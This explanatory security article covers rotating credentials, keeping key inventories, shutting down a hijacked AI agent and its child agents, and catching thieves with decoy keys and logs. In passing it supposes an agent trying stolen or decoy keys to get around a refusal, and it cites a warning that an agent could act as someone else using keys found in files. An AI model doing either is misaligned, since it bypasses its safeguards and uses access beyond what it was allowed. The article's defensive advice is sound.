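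GitGuardian says teams put off replacing keys because they fear an outage. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had such an outage on 21 March 2025. Its engineers left out a setting and installed new storage credentials in the wrong environment. They deleted the old credentials at 20:37 UTC, believing production had the new ones, and failures began about an hour later. According to Cyber Security News' *Password Rotation Error*, the outage lasted 1 hour 7 minutes, and all writes and about 35% of reads failed.

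For a routine replacement, the safe order is to create the new key, install it everywhere, confirm from the logs that production is using it, and only then cancel the old one. But a stolen key that can move money should be cancelled immediately, even if that stops refunds for a while.

### What to write down before a leak

To cancel a key without guessing what will break, the company needs an inventory. The support desk's entries for two of its keys might look like this:

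| | Payments key | Repository key |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Billing manager | Lead engineer |
| Scope | View charges, send refunds | Read and write one repository |
| Copies | Payments broker and its backup | Main broker and the build server |
| Dependants | Billing tool server, monthly accounts report | Engineering agent, nightly job |
| How to replace it | Two keys can work at once, so install the new one first | Only one key can work at a time, so pause the nightly job |

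The inventory should identify each key by a label and never contain the key itself. People forget dependants like the monthly report, because it could fail weeks after the change.

Roy Katmor, who heads the identity security vendor Orchid, suggests a similar list for each agent in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026). His list also records what the agent's accounts can do and how the agent behaves, so a reviewer can compare these with what the company approved.

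### Shutting down a hijacked agent

Suppose an attacker has taken over the engineering agent, which has started two child agents. The company could respond in this order:

1. Block the agent's identity at the broker, the authorisation server and the model gateway, and close its network connections. Save the machine's disk and memory for investigators.
2. Do the same for both child agents. A child with its own identity and token can keep working after its parent stops.
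3. Revoke refresh tokens first, then access tokens. If a service can't cancel an access token, assume the attacker can use it until it expires.
4. Look for access that the attacker created, such as new users, keys or scheduled programs. METR's attacker had added a login key to the machine.
5. Cancel and replace every static key that the agent could read, including any in messages, logs or memory. Test that each old key fails.
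6. Delete the cached copies. Also clear any server that remembers earlier login checks, because it may keep accepting a cancelled token for a while.
7. Rebuild the agent from a clean copy, give it a new identity and restore its access.

Step 5 should be short if the company uses a broker, because the agent never held the outside keys. Without a broker, the company has to replace all three of the agent's keys, and it may have to do so before finishing the earlier steps if one of the keys could be used to cause serious harm.

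| Mistake | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Giving new keys to the agent before rebuilding it | The attacker copies the new keys |
| Cancelling an access token but leaving the refresh token | The attacker gets a new access token |
| Replacing related keys gradually | The attacker uses an old key to read the new ones, as may have happened at Aqua Security |
| Deleting an old key before its dependants have the new one | Working services fail, as at Cloudflare |
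| Wiping the machine first | Investigators can't tell which secrets the attacker read |

### Decoys, names and unfamiliar addresses

The company can't start any of this until it notices the theft. AWS's audit log typically takes 5 to 15 minutes to deliver an event, according to CyberDesserts. At five calls a second, an attacker could make 1,500 to 4,500 calls in that time. The decoy credentials triggered alerts much sooner. In CyberDesserts' first case, the alert went out within about 20 seconds of the thief's first call.

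*Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) explains that AWS keys make good decoys because attackers want them and might expect to find them almost anywhere. The support desk could put a different decoy in each agent's runtime, so that an alert would identify which runtime had leaked. An agent looking for a way around a refusal might also try the decoy on its own, and the company would want to know that too.

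hrbrmstr writes that a thief can't tell a decoy from a real key. That's too confident, because *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that attackers can tune scanners to recognise decoys made from a template. The paper proposes decoys that match an organisation's own naming habits. A decoy also reveals nothing about a thief who takes only the real key.

Logs are more useful if each agent has its own identity. The payments company sees the same key whichever agent makes a request, so the broker has to record the agent's name and a request number that investigators can match with the payment. But a log entry only proves which credential someone used. McDaniel (2026) warns in *AI Insider Threat* that an agent can act as someone else if it finds another key in a file or log. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, but the point follows from how bearer tokens work. A record of which files and programs each agent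 opened could help investigators identify who really used the key.

Unfamiliar network addresses are another warning sign. If an agent tries to contact a destination that the firewall blocks, someone should find out why. The company should also get an alert when a key for an outside service is used from anywhere except the broker. Some of the credentials stolen from CyberDesserts turned up on machines that had never visited its server, so blocking the original thief's address wouldn't have stopped those machines. If the provider allows it, the company can also make the key work only from the broker's address.

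CyberDesserts suggests alerting when one IP address uses the same key to try at least three of four AWS services within ten minutes. The intruder in Sysdig's case changed IP address on nearly every request, which would have evaded that rule. Counting the services tried with each key across all addresses would be harder to evade.
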